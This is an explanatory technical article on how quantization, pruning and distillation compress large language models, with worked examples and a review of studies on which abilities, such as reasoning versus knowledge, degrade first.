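# Which language model capabilities degrade first under quantization, pruning and distillation

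## How quantization, pruning and distillation make a model smaller

A large language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and multiply the signals passing through the network. A computer running the model has to hold all the weights in fast memory, which is the main expense for large models. Ways of reducing this memory are called compression. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Pruning deletes weights or whole layers of the network. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher.

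Compression matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the person who compresses such a model is often not the developer who tested it. Moderate compression usually preserves average test scores but may damage particular abilities, and researchers disagree about which degrade first. Some find that models lose facts before they lose the ability to use information in the prompt, while others find that models keep facts but fail at reasoning. The methods do quite different things to the weights, so it is hard to judge that dispute without knowing how each one works.

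### What has to fit in memory

Developers have usually released weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB at 16 bits, 70 GB at 8 bits, 35 GB at 4 bits and 17.5 GB at 2 bits. The data-centre graphics cards common in this research hold 80 GB, so the 16-bit model needs two of them, the 8-bit model fits on one with little memory left for computation, and the 4-bit model fits easily. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) ran a 4-bit Llama 2 of this size on a single small board with 64 GB of memory in *AWQ*.

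Real files are somewhat larger than the calculated sizes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up about 62 GB at 16 bits, 34 GB at 8 and 18 GB at 4. The model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for any one token, but all 30 billion must be in memory. A smaller file can also be slower to run. The 4-bit version produced about 31 tokens a second, compared with 155 for the 8-bit version, because the serving software handled the 4-bit format badly.

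The memory that holds the weights also holds the KV cache. This cache contains two sets of intermediate values, called keys and values, which the model stores at each layer for every token so far and uses to compute the next one. It grows in proportion to the length of the text, and compressing the weights does not shrink it. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, put its size at about 9 GB for OPT-175B, a 175-billion-weight model, at its maximum length of 2,048 tokens, or between 4 and 5 MB per token. Engineers can also compress the KV cache by rounding its entries or discarding some, but that is a separate operation with its own risks, especially for long inputs.

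### Quantization

The simplest quantization scheme rounds each weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. Four bits can encode sixteen whole numbers, and a symmetric scheme uses the fifteen from −7 to 7. In a group with the weights 0.12, −0.50, 0.03 and 0.31, the largest absolute value is 0.50, so the grid spacing, called the scale, is 0.5/7, or about 0.0714. The quantizer divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result, and stores the whole number. When the model runs, the computer multiplies each stored number by the scale to get an approximation of the original weight.

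| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.68 | 2 | 0.143 | +0.023 |
| −0.50 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.000 | −0.030 |
| 0.31 | 4.34 | 4 | 0.286 | −0.024 |

The largest weight comes through exactly, since it set the scale, and the smallest vanishes. No weight can move by more than half a step, about 0.036, but for a small weight half a step may be all there is. Two bits make things much worse. A symmetric 2-bit grid has only −1, 0 and 1, the step is 0.5, and the group turns into 0, −0.50, 0 and 0.50, with the last weight off by 0.19. (Conventions differ a little: Lin and colleagues divide by 8 where this example divides by 7.)

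In practice, groups contain more than four weights because each group needs its own stored scale. Frantar and colleagues report that this adds about 0.15 bits per weight for groups of 128, or 1.3 GB for a 70-billion-weight model, and 0.02 bits for groups of 1,024. Smaller groups use more memory but are more accurate, because an unusually large weight coarsens the grid for fewer other weights.

Plain rounding keeps each weight as close as possible to its old value. GPTQ, the method of Frantar and colleagues, instead tries to preserve the layer's output, which is what the rest of the network receives. Let W be the layer's weights, X a sample of its inputs and Ŵ the rounded weights. GPTQ looks for a Ŵ on the grid that makes ‖WX − ŴX‖² small. It rounds one column of weights at a time and, after each, adjusts the unrounded weights to cancel as much of the new error as possible.

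The group above shows the effect. Suppose the inputs to the third and fourth weights are always equal, so that only the sum of the two weights, 0.34, matters. Plain rounding gives 0 + 0.286, which is 0.054 too low. GPTQ rounds 0.03 to 0 and passes the missing 0.03 on to the fourth weight, which becomes 0.34 and rounds to 0.357. The sum is now only 0.017 too high, even though the fourth weight has ended up further from its original value than before. In general the inputs are only partly correlated, and the correction to the remaining weights after rounding weight q is

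δ = −(w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq · (H⁻¹)_:,q, with H = 2XXᵀ,

where quant(w_q) is the rounded weight and H records how strongly the inputs vary together. The gain is large at low precision. On OPT-175B, 3-bit plain rounding raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts running text; lower is better) from 8.34 to about 7,300, which is to say it destroyed the model. GPTQ at 3 bits reached 8.68.

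The text that supplies the inputs X is called the calibration data. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each, drawn at random from a web crawl. That is about a quarter of a million tokens, whereas a modern model trains on trillions, so which errors count depends on a very small sample. Lin and colleagues object that GPTQ can overfit this sample and distort the model on other kinds of text. Whether the choice of sample favours some abilities over others is an open question for every method that uses calibration data.

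AWQ, their own method, relies less on the sample. It is based on the observation that between 0.1% and 1% of the weights matter far more than the rest, and that the size of the inputs is a better guide to which ones matter than the size of the weights. In a 3-bit version of the 6.7-billion-weight OPT model, plain rounding gave a perplexity of 23.54, compared with 10.86 for the intact model. Keeping 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits lowered it to 11.39 when the researchers chose the channels with the largest inputs, but only to 22.37 when they chose the channels with the largest weights.

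Mixing two precisions in one matrix is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects the important weights by scaling. It multiplies such a weight by some factor before rounding and divides its input by the same factor. This leaves the product unchanged apart from the rounding error, which shrinks by roughly that factor. Suppose the weight 0.03 in the example meets very large inputs. Doubling it gives 0.06, which rounds to 0.071, and halving the input makes the effective weight 0.036. The error falls from 0.030 to 0.006, and the other three weights round as before because 0.50 is still the largest value in the group. A factor large enough to change the group's maximum would widen the grid spacing for the other weights, and in the OPT test a factor of 2 did better than a factor of 4. AWQ therefore searches for the best factor for each channel, guided by the average size of the inputs.

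Papers label quantization set-ups by bit width. W4A16, for example, means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the intermediate values that flow between layers. GPTQ and AWQ normally use W4A16. The computer expands the weights back to 16 bits just before it multiplies, so the number of calculations stays the same and the speed-up comes from moving less data. In W8A8, both weights and activations have 8 bits, so the multiplication can run in 8-bit arithmetic. A capability loss under W8A8 may therefore come from rounding the activations, which W4A16 keeps at 16 bits.

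### Training for low precision

GPTQ and AWQ are post-training methods, which convert a finished model once. GPTQ needed about four hours on one GPU for a 175-billion-weight model. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding while training continues, usually keeping a full-precision copy of the weights, so that training moves the weights to values that still work after rounding. This takes far more computation. Some developers now do it themselves before release, though for years researchers thought it impractical for large models.

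According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI ran the later stages of training for its August 2025 gpt-oss models with the expert weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format that takes 4.25 bits per weight including the shared scales. The larger model's 116.8 billion weights take up 60.8 GiB, or about 4.5 bits per weight. The average is above 4.25 because the 2.1 billion weights outside the experts are stored in 16 bits. The model card reports that the larger model fits on a single 80 GB GPU and the smaller in 16 GB of memory, but its account of the quantization does not compare either model with an unquantized version.

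Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 with its expert weights stored as 4-bit integers. Artificial Analysis (2025) gives its size as about 594 GB, compared with just over 1 TB for the earlier 8-bit Kimi K2 Instruct. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* acknowledges that quantization often causes substantial performance drops in models that write long reasoning before they answer, and says this is why Moonshot used quantization-aware training. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, calls the result "lossless". That may be right, but the published scores cannot confirm it, because Moonshot reports all of them at 4 bits. Nobody has released a 16-bit version of such models, so there is also no uncompressed score to divide the compressed score by.

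A more radical step is to do the training arithmetic itself in 4 bits, which has measurably reduced quality. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) describes runs of the gpt-oss-20b architecture on a standard benchmark, where the final validation loss was 3.3350 for the 4-bit run and 3.3283 for the 16-bit run. The 4-bit run needed 5% more steps to reach a fixed quality target, or 20% more without a correction for weights that flip back and forth between neighbouring grid points. The gap in loss is small, but it measures average text prediction, so little can be inferred from it about any single ability.

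### Pruning

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, regardless of their position. The share of weights removed is the sparsity. Zeros save memory only if the file format skips them, and then it must record their positions. With one marker bit per position, a 70-billion-weight model at 50% sparsity and 16 bits takes about 79 GB, of which 70 GB is the remaining weights and 9 GB is the markers. Scattered zeros are also hard for a graphics card to exploit. The 2:4 pattern allows at most two non-zero weights in every group of four consecutive weights, which recent NVIDIA cards can multiply faster. However, it restricts which weights can be kept, so a group with four important weights still loses two.

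The obvious rule, deleting the smallest weights, fails badly on language models. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, found that on OPT-175B it preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and collapsed beyond 30%. The trouble is again the inputs. In large models a few of them run about a hundred times larger than the typical one, and a small weight on a huge input matters more than a large weight on a tiny one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore score each weight by its size times the size of its input:

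S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

Here W_ij connects input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖₂ is the norm of that input over the calibration data. The method, called Wanda, removes the lowest-scoring weights separately for each output. If the third of the four weights in the earlier example has an input of norm 20 and the others have inputs of norm 1, the scores are 0.12, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.31. To remove two of the four, the size rule would delete the weights of size 0.12 and 0.03. Wanda would instead delete those of size 0.12 and 0.31, and keep the 0.03 weight because its input is large.

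SparseGPT, developed by Frantar and Alistarh, scores each weight by w²/[H⁻¹]_jj, the error that remains after the other weights are adjusted as well as possible to compensate for its removal. After deleting weights, it adjusts many of those that remain, as GPTQ does after rounding. Sun and colleagues show that the score reduces to the square of Wanda's if correlations between inputs are ignored. Wanda doesn't adjust the surviving weights, so the two methods can give different models at the same sparsity. Both depend on calibration data, and Sun and colleagues used the same 128 passages of web text for each.

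Structured pruning removes whole components, leaving an ordinary smaller model that needs no special format. The coarsest form deletes entire layers. This can work because each layer adds its result to a running vector and passes the sum on, so if a layer adds little, the next one receives nearly the same input without it. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) measure the angle between the vector entering a block of consecutive layers and the vector leaving it. They delete the block with the smallest angle, then "heal" the join with brief further training on 164 or 328 million tokens. The blocks they could delete were mostly in the deeper part of the network, but never included the last layer. *ShortGPT* (2024) describes a simpler procedure that scores each layer separately by how much it changes the vector and deletes the lowest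 scorers.

The angle between a layer's input and output, averaged over sample text, is a crude measure of the layer's function. A layer that does little on most tokens could still be essential on a few, for instance at one step of a calculation, and those few tokens would hardly affect the average.

### Distillation

In distillation the small model learns from the large one's behaviour, and it matters a good deal which behaviour. One version uses the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a text the teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training pushes the student's probabilities p_S towards the teacher's p_T by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence

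Σ p_T(v) · log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) ),

summed over the tokens v. Ordinary training text shows only which token came next. The teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens were plausible, and how plausible, so each position carries more information.

The other version uses only the teacher's written answers, as ordinary training text, so it needs no access to the teacher's internals. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made the distilled versions of its reasoning model R1 this way, by fine-tuning existing Llama and Qwen models on outputs of the 671-billion-weight R1. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) describes this process and studies four of the students, which have between 7 and 70 billion weights. These students are compressed versions of R1 only in a loose sense, because their weights, and presumably most of the facts in them, come from their own earlier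 training. If a student fails to recall a fact that R1 can recall, it may never have learned it. For this reason, *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of all three methods, includes only students that derive directly from their teacher.

The usual way to make such a student is to prune first and distil afterwards. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) cut Llama 3.1 8B roughly in half in two ways. One version lost 16 of the 32 layers. The other kept all 32 but narrowed them, reducing the running vector from 4,096 numbers to 3,072 and the inner part of each layer from 14,336 to 9,216. Both versions have 4.5 billion weights. Because the researchers lacked Llama's original training data, they first fine-tuned the teacher on about 100 billion tokens of their own data, then trained each pruned model on the teacher's probabilities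 alone for 94 billion tokens. That is a small fraction of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the original, but nearly 300 times the most that Gromov and colleagues used for healing, so papers on "layer removal" can differ greatly in how much retraining follows it. The narrowed model performed better overall than the shortened one, consistent with the group's earlier advice in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) to prune width rather than depth for models up to 15 billion weights. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) has since applied the approach to Polish.

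Leaving overheads aside, quantization, pruning and distillation can each reduce a 70-billion-weight model from 140 GB to about 35 GB. Four-bit rounding keeps every weight but changes most of them slightly. Pruning to 75% sparsity deletes three quarters of the weights. Distillation trains a 17.5-billion-weight student, which need not keep any of the original weights and retains only as much of the teacher's behaviour as the training text brought out. The losses may differ even though the memory saving is the same.

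## What ordinary benchmark scores show and hide

Researchers usually measure what a compressed model has lost by running it and the original model on the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Retention is the compressed model's score divided by the original's, so a model that drops from 80% correct to 76% has a retention of 95%. Careful quantization to 8 or even 4 bits often gives retentions close to 100%, which is good evidence that it does little damage. It is weaker evidence that the model still behaves as it did, because the average score can stay the same while many individual answers change.

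### The case that little is lost

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. They compared the 16-bit originals with versions quantized to floating-point W8A8, integer W8A8 and W4A16. All five authors work at Red Hat AI, which publishes the quantization tool LLM Compressor jointly with the vLLM project, so their employer has a stake in the results. They do, however, report the score for each test.

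On older tests of knowledge, common sense and simple maths, the 8-bit versions retained an average of 99.75% of the original models' scores, and the 4-bit versions 99.36%. On six harder tests, every version averaged at least 96% of the original's score. The 4-bit models retained 98.9% on code generation, and every format retained at least 98% on a test with long inputs. Even on GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems that take several steps, the 4-bit version of the 8B model scored 82.9% and the original 82.8%. The group also quantized six of the models distilled from the reasoning model R1. At 4 bits, five of them retained between 97% and 99.5% on hard maths and science questions, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, retained 93.5%.

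These results are for well-tuned quantization. An earlier study found that the 8-bit integer version of the 405B model scored 10 points below the 8-bit floating-point version on the harder tests. Kurtić and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.7 points by choosing better settings and calibration data. A quantized model downloaded from elsewhere may not have been tuned as carefully.

The averages also understate the losses on the hardest maths. When Kurtić and colleagues discuss the worst losses on single tests in the harder set, they consider only tests on which the original model scored above 40, since ratios of small scores are unreliable. This sensible cutoff excludes the competition problems of MATH Level 5. On those problems, 8-bit integer quantization lowered the 405B model's score from 38.9 to 35.8, which is 92% of the original, and 4-bit quantization lowered the 70B model's score from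 26.1 to 24.4. The 8-bit floating-point version of the 70B model scored higher than the original, at 28.0, so some of this variation is noise.

Two comparisons from 2026 only partly support the claim that quantization is nearly lossless. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) covers five multiple-choice tasks. Three 4-bit methods left Llama 3.1 8B at or slightly above its original accuracy of 66.27%. On the 70B model, GPTQ also caused no loss, but accuracy fell by about 2.5 points with AWQ and about 6 with plain rounding. Von Rad and colleagues found larger losses in maths, where 4-bit GPTQ lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 76.80% to 71.57% on GSM8K and from 30.20% to 19.80% on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. They used default settings, which may explain much of the disagreement with Kurtić and colleagues, though the prompts also differed.

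### What perplexity misses

Papers that introduce a compression method nearly always report perplexity, which is

exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t) ),

where p(x_t) is the probability that the model gave to the t-th token of a text with T tokens. Because the formula averages log-probabilities, gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, a study from Microsoft Research, raise this as an objection to relying on it. Suppose the intact model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and the compressed model gives them 0.8 and 0.3125. The product is 0.25 in both cases, so the perplexity is 2 in both cases, although the compressed model has become much worse at predicting one of the tokens. When the group plotted the log-probabilities of quantized models on Wikipedia text, they looked like the original's with symmetric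 noise added. Noise of that kind leaves perplexity where it was.

In some cases that von Rad and colleagues measured, changes in perplexity did not reflect changes in GSM8K accuracy. A 4-bit GPTQ version of the R1 student built on Llama 8B had slightly better perplexity than the original, 12.96 compared with 13.15, but solved only 67.00% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71.04% for the original. SparseGPT at 50% sparsity raised the perplexity of Qwen3-32B only from 7.02 to 7.91, but its GSM8K score fell from 71.72% to 0.84%. Wanda raised the same model's perplexity more, to 8.69, but left its GSM8K score at 72.55%. The 0.84% score looks more like a complete breakdown in writing answers, or a fault in that one run, than a loss of mathematical ability.

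### Answers that flip

Accuracy can hide changes for the same reason. Dutta and colleagues call it a flip when an answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They applied six quantization schemes to Llama 2 and Yi chat models and tested them on seven standard question sets. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only an 8-bit GPTQ scheme that kept activations at 16 bits caused a negligible number of flips. When they pruned Llama 2 13B, flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed, even before accuracy on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in school, university and professional subjects) changed.

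Many wrong answers become right after quantization because wrong answers change more easily than right ones. This partly offsets the fact that only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer on a four-option question makes it right, while any change to a right answer makes it wrong. Wrong answers change more easily because they tend to have a smaller top margin, which is Dutta and colleagues' term for the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. On MMLU, the intact Llama 2 70B had an average top margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Rounding the weights changes the probabilities a little, which is enough to overturn a narrow lead but not a wide one. A 4-bit version of the model changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

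Suppose the intact model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At those rates, the 4-bit model changes 30 of the right answers and about 53 of the wrong ones. If 30 of those 53 become correct, accuracy is still exactly 60%, though 60 answers have flipped between right and wrong. This requires more than half of the changed wrong answers to become correct. Choosing at random among the other three options would correct only a third, but when a model is narrowly wrong, its second choice is often the correct option. The group's count of MMLU answers that changed from one wrong option to another is consistent with about that rate.

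Retention in this example is 100%. Survival, the share of originally correct answers that are still correct, is 95%. Survival better measures whether a model has lost particular abilities, because newly correct answers can't offset the lost ones.

The number of flips varied widely between tasks. With 8-bit and 4-bit versions from the bitsandbytes library, between 12% and 30% of answers flipped on GSM8K, but only 2% to 4% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Dutta and colleagues attribute the low rate on TriviaQA to the questions being easy for these models, which got about 80% right, because answers to easy questions flip less. Testing whether reasoning is more fragile than recall would require reasoning and recall questions of matched difficulty.

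To test whether flips matter to users, Dutta and colleagues ran models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 scoring the replies out of ten. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 before quantization and between 6.80 and 7.23 after. When they read the replies, they found that the 4-bit model often ignored instructions. For example, when asked to start every sentence with an A, it also capitalised the second word of each. But two quantized versions of Llama 2 13B scored about 0.3 points higher than the original, so the scores are noisy, and the group concedes that its reading was subjective. It describes flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not show up as worse performance.

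In the Amazon paper *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues object that answers also flip without compression. Computers round the result of each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The same model can therefore give different answers on different hardware, or when it handles a request alongside different other requests, even with random sampling switched off. For reasoning models, they cite accuracy differences of up to 9% from these causes. A compressed model's flip count is therefore hard to interpret without the count between two runs of the intact model.

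They also think Dutta and colleagues gave up on accuracy too soon. A drop of a point or two can be real, and a question-by-question comparison can show it. If compression did no harm, each question whose result changed would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a toss of a fair coin. (This is a one-sided version of McNemar's test.) Suppose that in the example above the compressed model lost 45 answers and gained 25, a drop of 2 points. A fair coin gives 45 or more heads in 70 tosses only about 1% of the time, so the loss is probably real. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions would give a standard error of 2.2 points, and the drop would look like noise.

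Kübler and colleagues could use this test to attribute drops as small as 0.3% to real degradation. Quantizing the KV cache and attention of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy by 0.79%, with a p-value of about 0.00002. So a model that retains 99% of its original accuracy may still be worse than the original. The total number of flips measures how much a model has changed, and the excess of losses over gains measures how much worse it has become.

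Flips also occur token by token as a model writes. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models with their originals on identical text. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, with a typical ratio of 1.05. Developers often report the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities, but the conversion from KL divergence to the share of changed tokens varied fourfold between models and texts. KL values from different reports are therefore a poor basis for comparing models.

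Felicio found that, for a given model and text, nine kinds of disturbance, including rounding, pruning and layer removal, changed the same number of tokens to within 5.5% at the same KL divergence. So if two compression methods produce the same KL divergence but damage different abilities, they probably change different tokens rather than a different number of tokens. The work is a single-author preprint, and most of the compression in it is simulated.

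### Less certainty at the same accuracy

A compressed model may keep its first choice but become less sure of it. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* measures this in 12 models with conformal prediction, using questions that each have six options. In the simpler of two versions, the researchers use half of the questions to find a probability threshold such that the options above it include the right answer 90% of the time. They then count how many options clear that threshold on each question in the other half. A higher count means the model is less certain.

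With 4-bit AWQ, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 66.27% to 67.60%, but its average set also grew, from 2.45 options to 2.53. Llama 2 13B lost one point of accuracy and its sets grew from 2.60 to 2.80. But 4-bit GPTQ shrank the sets of Llama 3.1 8B to 2.35 at almost unchanged accuracy, so the effect at this level of compression is small and doesn't always go the same way. Quantizing activations to 4 bits as well made the effect large. One method that does this, QuaRot, increased the average set of Llama 2 7B from 3.09 options to 5.65 out of six, which gives almost no information about the answer. However, accuracy also fell from 47.09% to 22.04%, so the damage was already clear without the set sizes.

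### Separate scores for separate abilities

Von Rad and colleagues made the broadest attempt to score abilities separately across all three kinds of compression. They tested seven methods, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and ran fewer tests on models from 0.6 to 70 billion weights. They pruned with Wanda and SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, each with and without the 2:4 pattern. They quantized with AWQ and GPTQ at W4A16, and with SmoothQuant at W8A8. SmoothQuant makes activations easier to round by shifting some of the difficulty onto the weights. The distilled models were Minitron-Depth and Minitron-Width, the shortened and narrowed versions of Llama by Sreenivas and colleagues, and Low-Rank Clone, a student derived from Qwen. The framework also scores efficiency and reliability, including safety.

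For each ability the score is the average retention over N tests,

S = (100/N) · Σ (compressed score / intact score).

The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

| Compressed version | Knowledge | Multilingual and cultural | Instruction following | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% | 83.66 | 68.20 | 72.96 | 40.15 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 85.54 | 73.53 | 88.25 | 47.50 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 61.12 | 51.66 | 43.52 | 30.68 |
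| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 67.66 | 59.35 | 51.78 | 29.93 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.78 | 96.48 | 100.00 | 87.41 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.92 | 90.10 | 89.41 | 81.20 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97.19 | 81.86 | 96.47 | 87.56 |
| Minitron-Depth | 92.25 | 66.05 | 49.42 | 46.96 |
| Minitron-Width | 95.12 | 65.29 | 44.72 | 61.35 |

Reasoning scores are lower than knowledge scores in every row, which von Rad and colleagues call a knowledge bias. The gap was smaller on Qwen 2.5 7B, where Wanda at 50% sparsity retained 90.36 on knowledge and 79.23 on reasoning, and GPTQ retained 99 on both. Low-Rank Clone still had a wide gap, retaining 91.94 on knowledge and 57.33 on reasoning.

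The other two columns, instruction following and multilingual performance, have no consistent rank across methods. Instruction following held up better than knowledge under SparseGPT at 50%, but worse than reasoning in Minitron-Width. Much of this variation may be chance, because the instruction-following score depends on a single benchmark of 300 prompts. For Wanda at 50%, its 95% confidence interval runs from 52 to 94. Wanda's intervals for knowledge (82 to 85) and reasoning (32 to 48) are far apart, so the difference between those two is reliable. Under GPTQ, the intervals for reasoning and multilingual performance overlap.

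The knowledge and multilingual scores only partly measure what their names suggest. The knowledge score averages five multiple-choice tests: MMLU, an easy and a hard set of school science questions (ARC), HellaSwag, where the model picks a plausible continuation of a passage, and PIQA, which covers everyday physical common sense. Only some of this material tests factual knowledge, and none of it specifically tests rare facts. Under Wanda, the model retained 66% of its score on MMLU but 94% on PIQA, so the common-sense questions raise the average. Half of the multilingual score comes from BBQ, a test of social bias. On the half that does test languages, the model retained 73% under Wanda.

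The researchers suspect that the bias arose partly because developers have long checked their methods on tests like MMLU and ARC, and so have selected methods that do well on them. In support, they found that calibration data rich in reasoning problems recovered part of the loss in pruned models. They also pruned one region of Llama 3.1 8B at a time, removing 9.62% of the weights, and report that whichever region they pruned, knowledge stayed above 92 while reasoning fell to between 10 and 21. This seems inconsistent with the table, where reasoning stayed between about 30 and 48 even after Wanda and SparseGPT removed 50% of the weights. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence about where in the network reasoning takes place.

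### Correcting for guessing

Raw retention can also mislead when some of the tests are multiple choice, because a model can earn points by guessing. In *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?*, Falcon-7B scores 24.43% intact and 24.55% after pruning with Wanda, a retention of just over 100%. But two of the six options, "I don't know" and "None of the above", are never correct, and a model that guessed among the other four would score 25%. The intact model did no better than that, so it had no measurable ability on these tasks for pruning to reduce.

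Chance correction rescales a score so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one. If g is the guessing rate, a score s becomes (s − g)/(1 − g). Dividing the corrected score of the compressed model by that of the intact model gives

corrected retention = (s_compressed − g) / (s_intact − g).

The guessing rate is 25% for questions with four options, 50% for questions with two, and practically zero when the model has to write out a number. The next table applies the correction to the scores that von Rad and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B and for the same model pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda.

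| Test | Guessing rate | Intact | Wanda | Raw retention | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 61.38 | 40.59 | 66% | 43% |
| ARC, hard | 25 | 53.50 | 44.97 | 84% | 70% |
| ARC, easy | 25 | 77.74 | 68.18 | 88% | 82% |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 79.12 | 68.23 | 86% | 80% |
| PIQA | 50 | 80.69 | 76.01 | 94% | 85% |
| GSM8K | 0 | 76.80 | 19.48 | 25% | 25% |
| MATH-500 | 0 | 30.20 | 7.60 | 25% | 25% |
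| GPQA-Diamond | 25 | 33.33 | 23.30 | 70% | below zero |

Adjusting for guessing changes the MMLU row most among the knowledge tests. The pruned model answers 40.59% of questions correctly, but it would get 25% by guessing, and it keeps only 43% of the original model's lead over guessing. The adjustment narrows the gap in retained performance between MMLU and GSM8K from about 41 points to about 18.

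GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, shows the opposite pattern. The pruned model scores 23.30%, slightly below the guessing rate, so there is no sign that it can answer these questions at all, even though its raw retention of 70% is the highest of the reasoning tests. Correcting for guessing lowers the overall knowledge score from 84 to 72. It lowers the reasoning score from 40 to 17 if GPQA-Diamond counts as zero, or to 25 if it is left out. Across the full sets of tests, the gap therefore widens a little, from 44 points to 55 or 47.

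Chance-corrected retention is less reliable when the original model scores close to chance. On GPQA-Diamond, the original model beats chance by about 16 questions, so a few lucky answers can change the corrected retention substantially. Kurtić and colleagues used a harder test set whose scores already include the correction. On GPQA in that set, the 8B model's score rose from 3.7 to 5.7 after 8-bit quantization, a retention of 154%, but this is not good evidence that quantization improves knowledge of science.

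MMLU and GSM8K still differ in other ways after the correction. On the knowledge tests, von Rad and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, so the right option needed only a slightly higher probability than the others. On GSM8K, the model had to write out its working, where one mistake can make the final number wrong. Some of the remaining 18 points may reflect the answer format rather than a difference between knowledge and reasoning.

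## Whether capabilities fail in a common order

The 18-point gap between MMLU and GSM8K could come from the subject matter, the answer format or the compression method. In the Northwestern University preprint *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, Wang and Bagci (2026) varied these three factors independently. They conclude that tasks with short answers fail in nearly the same order however the model is damaged, and that much of the disagreement between earlier studies comes from comparing tasks across formats. They also found two large exceptions, GPTQ and tasks with long answers.

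### Seven kinds of damage

Wang and Bagci damaged eight models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, in seven ways. Four of the models were sizes of Qwen2.5, and the others came from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families. Four of the methods were random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, which use calibration text. If that text determined what a model loses first, these three methods should produce a different order of losses from random damage.

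The models then answered 16 sets of 300 questions. Six sets were computer-generated: adding two, three or four two-digit numbers, naming a capital city, looking up a code in the prompt, and copying a nonsense word. The other ten came from benchmarks such as MMLU, PIQA and BoolQ. Each set had four formats. In the first, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave a few candidate answers. In the others, the model wrote the bare answer, wrote it inside a small JSON template (a data format with braces and quotation marks), or wrote it twice with a comma between. In total, there were more than 1,100 damaged versions of the models, ranging from slightly damaged to almost completely collapsed.

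They also preregistered each prediction, with its pass mark and a locked analysis script, before collecting the measurements to test it. Several later tests reused existing model outputs, so preregistration is a weaker safeguard for those tests.

### One strength for the damage, one fragility for the task

For each task and format, Wang and Bagci computed the chance-corrected retention c at each dose and fitted the formula

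c = exp(−n · h).

The strength h depends only on the damage and its dose, and the fragility n only on the task and format. If one task has a fragility of 1 and another has a fragility of 2, then when the first retains 90% of its lead over guessing, the second retains 0.9², or 81%. When the first retains 50%, the second retains 25%. The second task retains a smaller share of its lead at any strength of damage.

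Within each combination of model and type of damage, the formula explained between 70% and 95% of the variance. The researchers estimated the fragilities separately for each type of damage, so this fit doesn't yet show a common order. That would require the fragilities to match across types of damage. To compare tasks apart from their formats, the researchers split the logarithm of each fragility into a task effect and a format effect. Under random damage, the two effects together explained a median of 89% of the variance in that logarithm.

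Different damages to the same model had similar task effects. The effects of two random damages had a median correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the effects of compression had a median correlation of 0.875 with those of random damage. A few extremely robust or fragile tasks could account for much of this agreement, so the researchers left out the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one. The correlation between compression and random damage fell to 0.73, still far above 0.18, a level that correlations rarely exceeded when the task labels were shuffled. In the 32-billion-weight model, the effects of different random damages had a correlation of 0.84.

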